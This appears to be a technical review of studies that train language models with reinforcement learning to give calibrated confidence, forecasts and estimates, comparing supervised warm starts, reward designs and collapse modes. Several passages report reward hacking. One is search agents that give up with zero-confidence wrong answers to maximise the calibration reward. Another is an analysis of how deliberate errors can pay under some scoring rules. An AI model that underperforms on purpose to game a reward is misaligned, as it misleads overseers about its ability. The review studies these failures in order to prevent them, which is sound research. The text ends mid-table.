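They addressed the first problem by rewarding the model for matching a win rate calculated from past games in similar situations. Suppose the true probability of winning is 0.7. A single result has a standard deviation of 0.46, while the average of 100 independent games has a standard deviation of 0.046. If the average instead covered 100 plays from ten games, with ten plays each, the standard deviation would be about 0.14.

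An averaged label should also remove most of the bias from normalisation. If the label is 0.7 and the reward is minus the squared distance from it, a forecast of 0.7 gets a reward of 0 and a forecast of 0.9 gets −0.04, whatever happens in the game. Normalisation then changes the advantage of 0.9 from −0.02 to −1, which is larger in size but still has the correct sign.

To address the second problem, Singh and colleagues avoided applying the gradient to the reasoning. In one version, the model gave its forecast without any reasoning. In the other, it reasoned first, but a mask restricted the update to the forecast. With the mask, the model's arguments still led sensibly to its forecast.

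A 7B model trained this way, without SFT, was as well calibrated as the betting market when it forecast directly, and better calibrated than a much stronger model with no training on the task. But the stronger model matched its Brier score, and so did a simple table of win rates. Singh and colleagues attribute the market's small remaining lead to live information that neither model nor the table had. The result shows that RL without a warm start can teach a model known rates. It is weaker evidence that RL can discover rates nobody has worked out, because the label contained the known rates.

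This remedy also depends on having enough similar cases. According to the survey of forecasting agents, rates from a finite sample are still noisy, and a broader definition of "similar" reduces the noise only by mixing in games that differ in ways that matter. For one-off events such as elections, there may be no useful group of past cases. Levy used Polymarket prices as labels instead. After Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained on them, its average score rose from −1.66 to −0.42 (higher is better), above Claude 3.5 Sonnet's −0.62. But that score measures agreement with market prices, so it gives little evidence of whether the model could correct the market's mistakes.

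Outcomes are easier to average for budget estimates, because a developer can restart the agent several times from the same point and score an interval by how many of the new attempts fall inside it. Wang and colleagues did something similar for confidence when they sampled 50 responses to each question for CalibSFT. But recording ten restarts per probe would take far more computation, and Lin and colleagues scored each probe against the single attempt it came from.

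### Which of these faults a warm start could mend

Even a perfect warm start can't remove the bias that normalisation introduces. Suppose SFT has taught the model to forecast 0.7 for an event with that probability, and its answers split evenly between 0.69 and 0.71. The two answers are equally good, and without normalisation each has an expected advantage of zero. With normalisation, the expected advantage is +0.4 for 0.71 and −0.4 for 0.69, so RL immediately starts pushing a correct forecast too high. A KL penalty or a short run would limit the damage. Removing the division step eliminates the cause of the bias, but also loses the stronger updates that normalisation gives to rare successes.

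SFT on raw outcomes wouldn't remove the noise either. If seven out of ten similar events happen and the targets are "100%" and "0%", the model learns to write "100%" seven times out of ten instead of "70%". The warm start therefore needs averaged targets, as the reward does. With such targets it could help, because the model would begin RL close to the right values and need fewer noisy events to reach them.

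Damaged reasoning probably calls for a mask as well. SFT could teach the model to argue coherently, but RL could still change those arguments later. Singh and colleagues fixed the problem without SFT, and none of these experiments compared a mask with a warm start.

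## Estimation tasks learned without a warm start

The gene and football forecasters learned from RL alone, so estimation tasks don't always need a warm start. Five more studies trained models to judge their own answers or forecast events, with no SFT on that task before the main runs. All five report better estimates after RL, but in two of them some models ended up giving the same estimate for most questions.

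### Confidence learned from a base model

Damani and colleagues started with the least prepared model, Qwen2.5-7B before any instruction tuning, and trained it on 20,000 HotpotQA questions using GRPO without group normalisation or a KL penalty. Each question came with eight paragraphs. Two-thirds of the questions were missing one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer, so uncertainty was often justified.

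The RLCR reward is correctness minus the Brier score. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states p as its confidence, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p), or p². The reward therefore also favours the answer most likely to be right. The model received a separate reward, with the same weight as the calibration term, for putting its reasoning, answer, analysis of uncertainty and confidence in the required order.

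Damani and colleagues describe the untrained model as poor at following instructions, but they don't report how often its output was valid. When they tested it, they prompted it again whenever they couldn't extract a confidence. After RL, the model followed the format nearly perfectly.

On HotpotQA, RLCR raised accuracy from 39.7% to 62.1%, lowered ECE from 0.53 to 0.03, and raised AUROC from 0.54 to 0.69. Rewarding correctness alone gave about the same accuracy but left ECE at 0.37. The RLCR model used the whole range of confidences rather than repeating a single value that matched its accuracy. Its average ECE on six other datasets fell from 0.40 before training to 0.21 after.

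The same method worked less consistently on two instruction-tuned models. ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.79 to 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B-Instruct but only from 0.34 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B, and AUROC rose only to 0.58 for both.

### What a warm-up added

Damani and colleagues did use a warm-up in one of the runs. They also trained the base model on 15,000 maths problems, and RL alone lowered ECE from 0.39 to 0.10. But the model's analyses of its own uncertainty were generic and rarely mentioned particular steps of the solution. To improve them, the researchers ran SFT on 500 examples before repeating the RL. Each example combined the base model's own solution with an analysis by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. The examples contained no confidence scores, so this warm-up taught the model how to analyse its uncertainty without showing it what confidence to report.

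| Training | Accuracy, maths | ECE, maths | AUROC, maths | Accuracy, other questions | ECE, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL alone | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 50.9% | 0.25 |
| SFT, then RL | 72.2% | 0.08 | 0.78 | 43.8% | 0.18 |

The warm-up mainly helped the model tell right answers from wrong ones, but accuracy on questions outside maths fell seven points with it. Damani and colleagues found that the model often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number as its final answer. Adding a line to the prompt warning against this raised accuracy to 49.8%, so most of the loss came from this formatting error. They attribute the error to long RL training on maths, but RL alone on the same problems caused no such drop, so the warm-up probably contributed.

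### Training only the confidence

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on trivia questions with no SFT stage, and the model learned even though its confidence started in a narrow range. The model answered each question and then gave its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. RL trained only the confidence. The reward was the log score, rescaled from −1 to 1, and a response in the wrong format received −3.

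Before training, the model mostly wrote 8 or more. Afterwards, it used a wider range. ECE fell from 0.346 to 0.023, and AUROC rose from 0.586 to 0.859. Accuracy stayed at 63.1%, as expected when the updates don't affect the answers.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues don't report how often the model's output was valid at the start of training. The format was easy, though, because the model had only 11 valid confidences to choose from. Having so few choices may also help explain why RL led the model to the low values, which are harder to reach when a model can write any decimal between 0 and 1.

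Results varied with the model and the test. Qwen2.5-7B still had an ECE of 0.130 after training, down from 0.362, although its AUROC reached 0.893. On medical exam questions it had not trained on, the Llama model's ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.115. On commonsense questions, ECE did not improve, but AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64.

### Forecasts that needed safeguards

Training was less stable in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. The starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, had already been through SFT on 800,000 reasoning examples, but the researchers describe no SFT on forecasting. The reward was the negative Brier score, and an unreadable forecast received −1, the worst possible value. The model saw each question only once, in date order, because a second pass would have let it memorise the outcomes.

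A model trained with ordinary GRPO put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, many at exactly 0% or 100%. Without group normalisation, that share was 7.9%, but some responses switched between English and Chinese or turned into gibberish. The researchers warn that training can also collapse completely.

The safeguards were penalties for stray foreign text, gibberish and missing explanations, along with length limits and a rule for stopping early. With these safeguards and 100,000 training questions, 13.1% of forecasts were at the extremes, and gibberish was less common but did not disappear. The safeguards and the larger dataset were introduced together, so it is hard to say how much each helped.

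Both trained systems finished with lower, and therefore better, Brier scores and ECE than the untrained model, which scored 0.215 and 0.089. The averaged forecasts of the ReMax system scored 0.190 and 0.062, and GRPO without normalisation scored 0.192 and 0.054. OpenAI's o1, a much larger model, had a Brier score of 0.202, while market prices were well ahead at 0.151.

These figures count an unreadable forecast as 50%. The researchers don't give the share of unreadable forecasts at the start, but the untrained model already did better than a constant forecast of 50%.

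### Search agents that stopped trying

Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, applied RLCR to agents that search Wikipedia before answering. They used three instruction-tuned Qwen models with 3 to 7 billion parameters and describe no SFT stage. The agents stated their confidence from 0 to 100 and lost reward for format errors. If the confidence was missing, the program filled in a default value, so a correct answer still earned some reward. They don't report how often the models produced valid output before training.

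Search made the 3B model more overconfident. On Natural Questions (NQ), a set of real search-engine queries, its average confidence in wrong answers was 0.88 without search, 0.90 with search, and 0.95 after ordinary RL for search.

Xuan and colleagues then compared several rewards. One was RLCR, and another was RLCR with the Brier term cut to a third. A third reward, MSCR, gives at least 1 for any right answer and at most 0 for any wrong one, with the confidence affecting the reward only within those limits. The 3B model's results on NQ were:

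| Reward | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness and format only | 43.1% | 0.528 | 0.519 | 0.600 |
| RLCR | 22.3% | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.941 |
| RLCR, Brier term cut to a third | 44.5% | 0.307 | 0.313 | 0.677 |
| MSCR | 45.5% | 0.303 | 0.303 | 0.699 |

RLCR gave by far the best calibration but halved the accuracy. Its ECE and Brier score are equal, as they would be if the model wrote only 0 or 1 as its confidence. If so, the other figures imply that it wrote 0 on about 69% of the questions and got nearly all of those wrong. Xuan and colleagues call this reward hacking.

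The reward formula helps explain this. A model that gives up, answering wrongly with zero confidence, gets a reward of exactly 0. Before RL, the 3B model answered about 34% of NQ questions correctly when using search. If it wrote 0.9 after every answer, its average RLCR reward would be 0.34 − 0.54, or about −0.2, so it could raise its reward by giving up. With the Brier term cut to a third, the same answers would average about +0.16, which is better than giving up.

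The two gentler rewards preserved accuracy, but the confidences were still poor. A model that was right 45.5% of the time and always wrote 0.455 would have a Brier score of 0.248, better than the 0.303 for MSCR. On both datasets used for training, all three MSCR models scored worse than they would have by always giving their own accuracy as their confidence. On a separate set of factual questions, all three did better than a constant confidence would have.

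Model size also seems to matter. The 7B model trained with RLCR was more accurate on NQ than the one trained for correctness alone (65.2% against 61.1%), but less accurate on the separate factual questions (24.4% against 40.7%).

### A verdict on a database query

*Closing the Reflection Gap* (Zhu, 2026) uses the simplest estimate of the five. The agent turns a question into a query in SQL, a database language, and runs it. It then looks at the result and writes 1 if it judges the query correct or 0 if not. Zhu trained instruction-tuned models with 3 and 7 billion parameters using GRPO, without SFT. A correct query earned a reward of 1, and judging the query correctly earned a bonus of 0.1 during the first two-thirds of training only.

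Of the five, only Zhu reports how often the starting models gave a valid estimate. The rate was between 85% and 99%, depending on the model and whether it could make several attempts. After training, the rate was essentially 100%.

The main result concerns underconfidence, the share of queries the agent marked as wrong that were right. For the 7B agent with several attempts, underconfidence was 54.3% before training, 44.4% after RL for correctness alone and 7.7% after RL with the bonus. The last two figures come from two different trained agents, so the drop from 44.4% to 7.7% is a difference between those agents.

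The rate is also less impressive than it sounds, because it doesn't depend on how many queries the agent marks as wrong. Zhu's other figures imply that the agent trained with the bonus nearly always answered "right", marking only about 2% of its queries as wrong when 23.5% were. Its verdicts were correct 77.8% of the time, compared with 76.5% if it had always answered "right".

The 3B Qwen model did better with a single attempt. It caught more than a quarter of its errors, and at least 98.7% of the queries it marked as wrong were wrong. After RL for correctness alone, it had caught a similar share of its errors but marked many more correct queries as wrong.

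### Comparison with the budget runs

Lin and colleagues' two valid runs without a warm start stand out when set beside these five studies:

| Task | Model before RL | Valid estimates at the start | Do near misses earn more? | Would a constant estimate beat the starting model? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget (Lin and colleagues) | 7B, instruction-tuned | At least 11% of finishable probes | No | Yes | "Impossible" every time |
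| Confidence (Damani and colleagues) | 7B base | Not reported | Yes | Yes | ECE 0.53 → 0.03 |
| Confidence (Bani-Harouni and colleagues) | 8B, instruction-tuned | Not reported | Yes | Yes | ECE 0.35 → 0.02 |
| Forecasts (*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*) | 14B reasoning model | Not reported | Yes | No, if the constant is 50% | ECE 0.09 → 0.06 |
| Confidence after search (Xuan and colleagues, 3B with RLCR) | 3B, instruction-tuned | Not reported | Yes | Yes | Low ECE, half the accuracy |
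| Verdict on a query (Zhu, 7B) | 7B, instruction-tuned | 85% | No, only two verdicts | Slightly | "Right" about 98% of the time |

Only Zhu directly measured how often the model gave valid answers at the start of training, so the evidence on this is thin. Damani and colleagues used a base model that was bad at following the format, and RL still taught it to do so. But they rewarded valid format separately, and three of the other studies penalised invalid output, whereas the budget reward gave an invalid answer 0, the same as an interval that missed. A confidence is also easier to write than an interval.

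The clearest difference concerns near misses. The budget reward gave no more for a near miss than for a wild one. Under a Brier reward, stating 0.6 when the true chance is 0.7 lowers the expected reward by only 0.01. Two different confidences in equally correct answers also always receive different rewards, so GRPO can compare them even when neither is good. Zhu's task has no near misses, but with only two possible verdicts the agent can easily sample both.

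A model doesn't necessarily collapse to a constant answer just because that answer earns reward. On HotpotQA, the model that Damani and colleagues trained learned to vary its confidence, though it would have earned about 0.41 per question, compared with 0.39 for always stating 0.62 at the same accuracy. The size of the constant answer's reward doesn't determine whether a model collapses either. *Do Your Own Research* (2026), which trains a forecasting agent with GRPO, uses 1 minus the Brier score as its reward, so a constant 50% earns 0.75 every time. But GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so adding 1 to every reward changes nothing.

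How easily a model can stop giving the same answer may matter more. If a model always states a confidence of 0.6, an occasional 0.7 after a right answer immediately earns more reward. A budget model that always answers "impossible" earns more reward for an occasional interval only if the interval contains the true figure.

Two comparisons nearly test the third condition separately, because they change the reward and keep the same starting model. Xuan and colleagues cut the Brier term to a third, which made giving up less attractive and prevented the loss of accuracy. In a small experiment by Damani and colleagues, a 7B model saw up to five random draws from five options and had to predict the next one and state its confidence. It could also decline by writing −1 with zero confidence, which earned a reward of 0.

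With the Brier score in the reward, the model predicted 34.4% of draws correctly and had an ECE of 0.02. With the log score, it declined nearly every time and had perfect calibration but an accuracy of zero. An honest prediction with a 34% chance of being right earns about +0.12 on average with the Brier score and −0.30 with the log score, so the log score made declining the better choice.

The same change did not cause a collapse on HotpotQA, where the log-score model still reached 59.5% accuracy and an ECE of 0.07. Declining would have raised the expected reward there too, on any question the model had less than about a 65% chance of answering correctly. One possible reason is that the prompt in the small experiment told the model it could decline, whereas on HotpotQA the model would have had to discover this. The budget prompt also offered "impossible" as an answer.

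None of the five studies varied the starting rate of valid answers or the reward for near misses on its own, and none required the model to give an interval or a quantity. They therefore show that RL can teach a model to estimate without a warm start, but not that it could have taught Lin and colleagues' model to estimate token budgets. A direct test would repeat their run from the same untrained model, with partial credit for intervals that just miss.

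## What a supervised warm start supplies, how much is needed, and what it costs

A warm start can teach a model the answer format, help it distinguish between cases, and add to the answers that RL can reinforce. Most experiments do all of this in one round of SFT, so it is hard to know which part was necessary for RL. Some of the most useful evidence comes from models that learned to solve puzzles or search the web rather than to estimate.

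### From no readable answers to nearly all

The clearest example of a warm start teaching output format is a Stanford student project, *Calibrated Reinforcement Learning for LLM-Guided Perturbation Screen Design* (Thieme, 2026). Qwen3-8B had to predict whether reducing one gene's activity would change another's, and state its confidence, in a fixed data format. The untrained model produced no predictions that the program could read. Thieme then ran SFT on 952 correct, readable predictions from Claude Sonnet 4.5, along with the reasoning behind them. Afterwards, 97% of the model's predictions were readable.

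Thieme concludes that RL could not have worked without this step. That is probably true for the reward used, since RL has nothing to compare when all of a model's answers are unreadable. But Thieme describes no RL run from the untrained model, and a simpler answer format might have made the step unnecessary. The smaller model that Bereket and Leskovec trained on similar gene data needed no SFT, but it only had to write a percentage.

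A model can also learn a format without the skill that goes with it. In *Internalizing the Future*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter search agent to describe, before each action, how its plan would unfold and to state the probability that it would succeed. After SFT, 99.86% of the agent's outputs had the right format, but it averaged 37.4% on seven sets of questions, while an agent whose SFT examples contained no forecasts averaged 38.2%. RL then raised the scores to 47.0% with forecasts and 46.1% without. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model from the budget experiment, also gained little from the forecasts. After SFT it scored 45.8% with them and 45.5% without, and after RL it scored 53.5% with them and 54.8% without.

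These scores measure the agent's answers, so they are only indirect evidence about its forecasts. The training labels may be part of the problem. Another model, DeepSeek V3.1, chose the confidence targets after seeing how the attempt continued, and its prompt described that continuation as a verified path to success. The labels therefore contain little information about how often such plans fail. Zhang and colleagues accept that the labels may be inaccurate and rely on RL to correct them.

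### A search agent that stopped searching

The same team also ran RL with no SFT. Late in training, this agent stopped calling the search tool it needed and guessed the answer in one turn. Its average score was 23.3%, compared with 38.2% after SFT alone and 46.1% after SFT and then RL.

Lack of exposure can't explain this, because the model had trained on 200 billion tokens of agent recordings, including 60 billion from web research, before any of these runs. Zhang and colleagues blame the sparse reward, which led the agent to settle on an easy but poor strategy. A correct answer scored 1, a wrong answer scored 0, and an invalid action subtracted 0.01. A guess was right almost a quarter of the time and needed no tool, whereas a search was rewarded only if the agent wrote a valid query, read the results and then answered correctly. Once the agent always guessed, none of its sampled attempts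 contained a search, so RL had no searching to reinforce. The budget model that always answered "impossible" was stuck in much the same way.

Some search agents don't need a warm start, though. The 3B agent that Xuan and colleagues trained without SFT became more accurate when the reward covered only correctness and format. It started from an instruction-tuned model, which may have made its tool calls reliable enough from the beginning.

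On harder searches, SFT may supply only a small part of the final ability. In *InfoAgent*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) recorded OpenAI's o3 solving research questions that took about 20 tool calls on average, then fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on the recordings. This raised accuracy on BrowseComp, a set of web questions with hard-to-find answers, from 1.0% to 4.7%. RL then raised it to 15.3%. The warm start therefore accounts for about a quarter of the total gain, although RL might have achieved much less without it.

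### Telling cases apart, and a model worth staying near

In the budget experiment, all of the gain in judging feasibility came from SFT. In the gene experiment, the gain was split differently between SFT and RL. Thieme measured predictions there by F1, which combines the share of predicted effects that were real with the share of real effects that the model found. A perfect score is 1.

| Model | F1, familiar cell types | ECE, familiar cell types | F1, new cell type | ECE, new cell type |
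|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.498 | 0.097 | 0.405 | 0.166 |
| Qwen3-8B after SFT | 0.580 | 0.083 | 0.428 | 0.091 |
| Qwen3-8B after SFT and RL | 0.749 | 0.054 | 0.745 | 0.071 |

On a cell type not seen in training, the student was barely better than its teacher after SFT, and most of its ability to tell real effects from absent ones came from RL. One likely reason is that the SFT examples included only predictions Claude had got right, so they left out the cases Claude found hardest. Lin and colleagues' SFT examples did not depend on what another model could already predict.

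The RL reward was a version of RLCR. A run that rewarded only correctness reached an F1 of 0.730 and an ECE of 0.062, so the Brier term made little difference. The gap in ECE is well within the margin of error.

The warm start alone did not prevent RL from making the model worse. In a run without a KL penalty, F1 rose briefly and then fell to 0.43 by step 240, well below its value before RL. Thieme reports that the model had learned to always predict "no effect", the more common outcome, with high confidence. The model must still have predicted an effect sometimes, since its F1 would otherwise have been 0, but it had clearly shifted toward "no effect". With a KL coefficient of 0.04, F1 stayed above its starting value throughout.

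This result suggests that a warm start can also make the KL penalty more helpful, by providing a better reference model. In the budget runs without SFT, the penalty pulled the policy back towards an untrained model that earned almost no reward, whereas in the gene experiment it pulled the policy towards a model that already made useful predictions.

### How much SFT before RL takes hold

Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, varied the amount of SFT directly. Their models played Sudoku, Sokoban and Futoshiki (a number puzzle with inequality signs) one move at a time, and received a reward of 1 for a solved puzzle and 0 otherwise. These tasks did not involve estimation.

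The experiment had three variants, which differed in what the model saw before each move:

- **Move list** (action-sequence): the starting board and the moves made so far. The model has to work out the current position for itself.
- **Current board** (Markov): only the current position.
- **Full record** (state-action-sequence): every earlier board and move, plus the current position.

To test how much SFT is needed, Yuan and Xie fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 18,000 Sudoku examples and ran RL from checkpoints saved after 21%, 43%, 64%, 86% and 100% of the SFT steps. The reward stayed at zero in all three variants when RL started from the 21% checkpoint. The current-board and full-record models began to learn from the 43% checkpoint, but the move-list model's reward was still zero. Even from the 100% checkpoint, the move-list model never matched the reward that the current-board model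 reached from the 43% checkpoint. If SFT went through the data once, 21% is about 3,800 examples and 43% is about 7,700.

The main experiments used between 4,000 and 10,000 SFT examples for each puzzle. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded after SFT, and then after RL:

| Model and puzzle | Move list | Current board | Full record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, Sudoku | 0.3% → 0.0% | 20.0% → 86.0% | 22.4% → 83.0% |
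| Qwen2.5-3B, Sokoban | 0.5% → 1.0% | 0.2% → 89.7% | 0.6% → 43.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Futoshiki | 6.6% → 61.3% | 8.5% → 79.8% | 16.6% → 67.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, Sudoku | 16.1% → 93.5% | 34.2% → 97.1% | 8.6% → 91.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | 0.2% → 2.3% | 0.4% → 76.1% | 1.4% → 57.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, Futoshiki | 0.0% → 0.1% | 0.1% → 75.0% | 0.3% → 44.4% |

One explanation that fits the first row is that SFT has to make successes common enough for GRPO to reinforce them. GRPO sampled a group of eight attempts per puzzle. If each attempt has a 0.3% chance of success, only about 2% of groups contain a success. At 20%, about 83% do.

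The second row is an exception, because the current-board model started Sokoban with fewer successes than the move-list model but finished at 89.7%, against 1.0%. So no single success rate marks the point where a warm start is sufficient. Yuan and Xie argue that the important factor is how widely a model can apply what it learns from each success. Many different sequences of moves lead to the same position, and a model given the position can apply one lesson to all of them, while a model given only the moves has to learn separately that those sequences are equivalent.

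The same might apply to budget estimates, where the model reads the record of an attempt. Replacing that record with a shorter summary of the current position might reduce the amount of SFT needed, but it could also remove useful evidence. The number of tokens an agent used on earlier turns helps predict how many it will use on later ones.

The amount of SFT needed also depends on the reward. In another test, Yuan and Xie skipped SFT and scored every move exactly, using a program that checked whether the puzzle could still be solved. Qwen3-4B then solved 97.8% of Sudokus from the current board and 90.8% from the move list. This shows that the model had needed SFT partly because the ordinary reward came only at the end. Few estimation tasks offer such a precise signal for each move.

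Warm starts for estimation have been smaller. Lin and colleagues used 794 examples, repeated up to five times, and Thieme used 952. Razin and colleagues got most of the benefit on text-generation tasks from SFT on 1% of the inputs. These amounts worked, but they are not minimums. A model should need fewer examples to learn a format it can already partly produce than to learn a puzzle it cannot solve.

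### When SFT removes the variety that RL needs

In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) found a case where a warm start did harm. They collected maths problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed to solve in 128 attempts and compared several ways of training on them. One began with SFT on complete solutions, such as those written by people. Another gave the model only the opening of each solution, let it write the rest, and kept the completions that reached the right answer. The POPE method uses no SFT and gives the model the opening of a solution as a hint during RL.

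| Training | Hard problems, 1 attempt | Hard problems, 16 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | HMMT 2025, 1 attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% | 29.1% |
| RL alone | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% | 31.0% |
| SFT on full solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% | 33.9% | 24.5% |
| SFT on openings and the model's own completions | 5.1% | 24.5% | 38.1% | 30.1% |
| RL with hints (POPE) | 15.5% | 42.5% | 53.1% | 37.8% |

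AIME and HMMT are maths competitions. SFT on full solutions made the model worse at AIME than it had been before training, so the damage extended beyond the hard problems.

Qu and colleagues describe both SFT rows as SFT followed by RL, but another passage reads as if the rows covered SFT alone. If they do cover SFT alone, the table exaggerates the harm from a warm start. Separate training curves show a run that did apply RL after SFT on the model's own completions. In that run, entropy collapsed and stayed low, and the model solved almost no more hard problems than with RL alone and considerably fewer than with POPE.

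If a policy gives one answer 99% of the time, about 85% of groups of 16 samples contain only that answer, and GRPO can learn nothing from those groups. On a hard problem, the successful approach is likely to be rare, and a policy whose samples are near-copies of each other will seldom try it.

A useful starting model for RL has to vary its answers in ways that sometimes succeed. Qu and colleagues report that stopping SFT early did not produce such a model. It left the model with high entropy, but unable to write reliably in either its own style or that of the solutions. Adding an entropy bonus during RL did not help either. Entropy grew out of control, and about as few hard problems became solvable as with ordinary RL.

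The gene experiment had a similar problem on an actual estimation task. After SFT, the sampled predictions for a prompt tended to all agree, and at least 82% of the early RL steps had no variation in correctness. Thieme responded by keeping only prompts that an earlier copy of the model had answered correctly in one, two or three of four attempts. The share of real effects among the training prompts also rose, from about 15% to 40%. These changes, together with a modified loss and unscaled rewards, reduced the share of steps without variation to zero. SFT may not have caused the original problem, because the unreadable predictions the model made before SFT would have given RL no variation either.

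### Why some warm starts widen the range of answers

CalibSFT, the warm start for confidence by Wang and colleagues, had the opposite effect: the model used many more distinct confidence values afterwards. The two results are compatible because SFT teaches a model to reproduce its targets in proportion to how often they occur. If a prompt has a single target, the loss is lowest when the model writes that target every time. If the model can't tell apart similar prompts whose targets are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 in equal numbers, the loss is lowest when it writes each value a third of the time. A group of 16 answers will then almost always contain different values for RL to compare.

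This variety worsens the model's score before RL begins. If the true chance of being right is 0.5, a model that switches at random between 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 has an expected Brier score 0.06 worse than one that always writes 0.5. RL has to recover that loss by teaching the model when each value is appropriate.

The examples also have to vary in the part of the answer that RL is meant to improve. Wang and colleagues spread out the confidences, which RL then had to adjust. The maths problems required varied reasoning, but even SFT on the model's own completions narrowed the answers, so such completions are not enough if they cover too few approaches.

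Repetition probably matters too. Qu and colleagues went through their SFT data three times and attribute the loss of entropy to memorised solutions. In the Sudoku ablation, the full-record model kept benefiting from more SFT up to the full 18,000 examples. A large set of different examples seems less likely to narrow a model than a small set repeated many times, although no experiment here compares the two on one task.

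The failed run from ±100-token intervals showed that, for budget estimates, the targets' width matters as well as their variety. A developer could sample several answers per probe from each SFT checkpoint and start RL from a checkpoint that produces valid answers with unequal rewards. Accuracy alone would be a poor guide, since a model can be highly accurate while giving the same answer in every sample.

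### Alternatives to SFT followed by RL

The simplest alternative is to stop after SFT. In the puzzle experiments, SFT alone on a larger dataset did better than a small warm start followed by RL where RL stalled. The move-list version of Qwen2.5-3B solved 48.0% of Sudoku attempts with SFT alone and none with the warm start and RL. On Futoshiki, the corresponding figures for Qwen3-4B were 57.9% and 0.1%. Where RL worked, the smaller warm start and RL did better. The current-board version of Qwen2.5-3B reached 89.7% on Sokoban this way, compared with 52.5% with SFT alone. The SFT sets differed in size, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of RL.

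SFT alone also works well for training confidence when good targets are available. Xi and colleagues used it to correct a model's stated confidence after their RL runs had failed to change it. However, somebody has to produce the targets, and the model cannot improve on them.

POPE keeps RL but replaces the warm start with hints. For each problem, Qu and colleagues looked for the shortest opening of a known solution from which the model could succeed at least once, and they included it as a hint in half of the training prompts. They never trained the model on the hint text itself. What the model learned with hints carried over to the same problems without them. This transfer seems to depend on the model going back over the hinted steps in its own words. When instructed not to repeat or rephrase them, it did better with hints but worse without them. A budget probe might use a similar hint,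 such as a rough range for the remaining tokens, in half of its training prompts.

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reverses the order and places SFT after RL. This makes sense when RL has improved a model's answers but distorted its confidence, because SFT can then correct the confidence and no later RL stage will undo the correction. Reversing the order would not have prevented the budget collapse, which happened while RL was training the estimates themselves.

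CaOPD (2026) uses distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher, but gives the confidence its own separate targets. Although a student can usefully copy a better model's reasoning, its confidence should reflect how often its own answers are right. Suppose the teacher answers 90% of some type of question correctly and outputs a confidence of 0.9, while the student still gets only 60% right after training. If the student copies the 0.9, its expected Brier score is 0.33, which is worse than the 0.24 it would get by outputting 0.6, its own success rate.

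## Designing the reward so that honest estimates pay

The other common remedy is to change the reward. When a model states its confidence, the reward has to favour correct answers as well as honest confidence estimates. If the reward depends only on how honest the estimate is, the model can score well by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating very low confidence in it.

### What closes the loophole

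Tan and colleagues work this out in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. They write a reward as two functions of the stated confidence c. A right answer earns f(c) and a wrong one earns g(c). If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

E(c, p) = p·f(c) + (1 − p)·g(c)

They then set three conditions:

- f rises with c and g falls, so confidence pays when the answer is right and costs something when it is wrong.
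- For every p, the expected reward is highest at c = p. This is the proper scoring rule again.
- The expected reward of an honest answer, E(p, p), rises with p, so a better answer always pays more.

They prove that any proper scoring rule meets the condition on f and g, but such a rule can still fail the condition on effort. A model can always lower its chance of being right by writing nonsense. Suppose an honest answer with a 20% chance of being right earned more reward on average than one with a 40% chance. A model with a 40% chance could then earn more by writing nonsense half the time and stating 0.2 as its estimate.

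Under a proper scoring rule, the honest reward changes with p at the rate f(p) − g(p). The effort condition therefore holds if a right answer never gets a lower reward than a wrong answer given with the same confidence. Since f rises and g falls, checking this at zero confidence is enough.

The Brier score fails this check when it is the whole reward. At zero confidence, a right answer earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0. Adding 1 for a right answer, and giving the Brier penalty a weight k, changes the honest reward to p − k·p(1 − p). That is p² if the weight is 1, as in RLCR, and p(2p − 1) if the weight is 2:

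| Chance of being right | Brier score only | Correctness and Brier, weight 1 | Correctness and Brier, weight 2 | Deliberate error at zero confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.16 | 0.04 | −0.12 | 0 |
| 0.4 | −0.24 | 0.16 | −0.08 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | −0.24 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 0.8 | −0.16 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0 |

An honest attempt always beats a deliberate error with a weight of 1, but with a weight of 2 it does so only if the model has a better than even chance of being right. If the reward is correctness plus the log score at full weight, that chance must be above about 0.65.

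Tan and colleagues also show how to build safe rewards, under which a model never gains from a deliberate error. The reward combines many quizzes, each with its own threshold t. A quiz gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining, and takes away t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering is better than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above 0.75. Stating a confidence of c counts as answering every quiz with a threshold below c and abstaining from the others. The reward is the sum of the quiz scores, with any non-negative weights on the quizzes. Weights of 2(1 − t) give exactly the RLCR reward.

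### Models that learned to be wrong

Tan and colleagues tested these rewards on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using SFT followed by GRPO without group normalisation. For SFT, the model answered 1,024 training questions in one format, a program rewrote the valid responses in another, and the model trained once on the rewritten versions. This taught the model only the format, and its accuracy (25%) and ECE (0.70) on BigMath, a set of maths problems, did not change.

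The table gives accuracy after RL. DeepMath is a harder set of maths problems. The modified HotpotQA removes two passages from each question, and these may be irrelevant or contain the answer.

| Reward | BigMath | DeepMath | HotpotQA | Modified, relevant passages kept | Modified, relevant passages removed |
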